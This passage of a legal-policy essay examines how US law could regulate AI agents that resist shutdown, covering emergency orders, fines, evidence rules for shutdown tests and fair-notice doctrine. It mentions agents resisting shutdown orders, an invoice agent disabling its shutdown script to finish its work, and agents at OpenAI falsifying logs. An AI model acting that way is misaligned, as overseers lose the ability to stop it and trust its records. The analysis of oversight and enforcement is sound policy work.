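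The June 2026 order against Anthropic had even fewer safeguards. War on the Rocks reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter on a Friday afternoon, after a 24-hour scramble, and that the restriction covered even the company's foreign employees. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department most likely used export-control rules that let it impose a licence requirement immediately by letter. In Small Wars Journal's summary, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein complains that no coherent framework governs when, or by what standard, the government may do this. The House bill would at least name a trigger, require a report to Congress and provide for court review.

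Congress could supply the missing standard in two sentences. The first would let the Secretary issue an order on reasonable grounds to believe that an incident had occurred. The second would end the order after 14 days unless the government persuaded a judge that the incident had more likely than not occurred. The lower standard suits an emergency, and the higher one would apply once investigators had had time to read the logs.

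The fines come later and require more process. The Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing the daily fines of up to $2 million, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. The Secretary can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who may sue in federal district court.

A $20 million fine is about 15 days' revenue for the smallest company the bill covers, which takes in $500 million a year from the technology. But a company with more than $7.3 billion a year in revenue from its model takes in over $20 million a day, so paying the fine could cost it less than shutting the model down. A court order is the stronger threat to such a company, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

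### Would a court admit the evidence?

Federal agencies generally don't have to follow the rules of evidence that apply in federal trials, so the Secretary could base an emergency order on a test that would be inadmissible at trial. The main obstacle to using a test at trial is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

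The Supreme Court listed some signs of reliable expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Judges treat these signs as a guide.

| Daubert factor | How a shutdown test would fare |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method, and have they done so? | Yes, if the testers publish the procedure and someone preserves the model version |
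| Have other experts reviewed it? | They can review the procedure, but not scenarios that the regulator keeps secret |
| What is its known or potential rate of error? | Unknown unless testers have tried it on agents known to resist and agents known not to |
| Do standards control how testers run it? | No official standard exists for shutdown tests |
| Do experts in the field generally accept it? | They accept repeated trials, but disagree about what resistance in a trial means |

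The error rate is the weakest point, especially when an AI model scores the transcripts. Suppose an agent resists 0.5 per cent of orders, and the AI judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of the trials without resistance. In 3,000 trials, the judge would flag about 15 real cases and 30 false ones. The measured rate would be 1.5 per cent, so the agent would fail a 1 per cent limit even though its true rate is below it. A judge that is right 99 per cent of the time is therefore too inaccurate to use alone. People would have to read the 45 flagged trials, which is a day's work, and a sample of the others, because the judge may also have missed real cases.

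The agent's own commands are the conduct on trial, not expert opinion. The AI judge's scores are different, because "this reply shows resistance" is an opinion whether a person or an AI makes the statement. If a human expert relies on the AI judge, Rule 702 applies and the expert has to show that the AI judge is reliable. If a technician only prints out the scores, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

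The judiciary drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The revised draft (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. According to the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, though studies showing a low error rate can justify the opposite finding.

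Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the Committee declined to recommend it and put it off for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule was then at least three years from taking effect. The American Bar Association thinks the existing rules already cover the problem, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). An October symposium was due to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. A regulator would still be wise to design its test around the draft's questions, since a judge can already ask most of them under Rule 702.

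Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another way to fill the gap. The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from testifying about what another person told them outside court, and Bellin would extend it to statements by AI. The Committee doubts that the rule fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

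Bellin's change would also make it hearsay for a prosecutor to use a message from the invoice agent, such as "I disabled the script", to prove that it had done so. But the existing rules let a court use employees' statements about their work against their employer, and a judge might treat a company's agent the same way. The prosecutor could avoid this dispute by using a log of the agent's commands instead.

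Logs can be falsified too, as agents at OpenAI did with some of theirs. The Committee has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), that would suit this case, although it is aimed mainly at fake recordings. A party that claims generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The Committee doesn't think courts need this rule yet, so for now a party offering a log needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine.

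The company wants to keep its weights and system prompt secret, and the regulator wants to keep its test scenarios secret. A judge can restrict such material to lawyers and named experts. But the defence must be able to examine the scenarios that the agent failed, so the regulator should plan to retire those after a trial.

In a criminal prosecution, the people who ran the shutdown test may have to testify themselves. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert can't pass on an absent analyst's findings to the jury if the analyst made them for use as evidence. Most lower courts seem to go further and stop the expert from relying on the analyst's report at all, according to a survey the Committee discussed. A regulator that hires a laboratory should therefore make sure the testers will still be available years later.

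### Does a vague ban give fair notice?

A company could accept all this and still object that it could not have known what the law forbade. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to be clear enough that ordinary people can understand what they prohibit and officials cannot enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury. The clause was too vague because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was too much.

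The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar weakness because it bans a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence without specifying how likely that must be. A ban on the ability to subvert shutdown commands would be just as vague unless it specified the shutdown mechanism. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) makes a related argument that kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" when a shutdown is justified.

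Supporters of a ban can reply that valid laws often use broad words such as "unsafe" and "reasonable". Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation because companies can get legal advice or ask the agency what a rule means. Courts tolerate still more when the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. A published test would remove much of the remaining doubt. The agency could also give rulings in advance and allow companies a year to adapt whenever it makes the test harder.

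Even if the published test defines the mechanism, the conditions and the 1 per cent limit exactly, a developer won't know whether its model complies until it has run the trials. The law should therefore give developers a fair chance to test and repair a system before any penalty applies.

The Kill Switch Act raises the notice problem mainly through its duty to report. A provider that reads "loss-of-control scenario" narrowly might not report an agent that disabled its shutdown script to finish its work. If the Secretary reads the phrase broadly, fines of up to $2 million a day could start after 15 days. The bill excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, but a deliberate decision not to report may not qualify as either. Providers would probably report every doubtful case, which is tolerable if the reports are short. The emergency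 power needs less precision to give notice, because a company faces the $20 million fine only after receiving an order that specifies what it must do.
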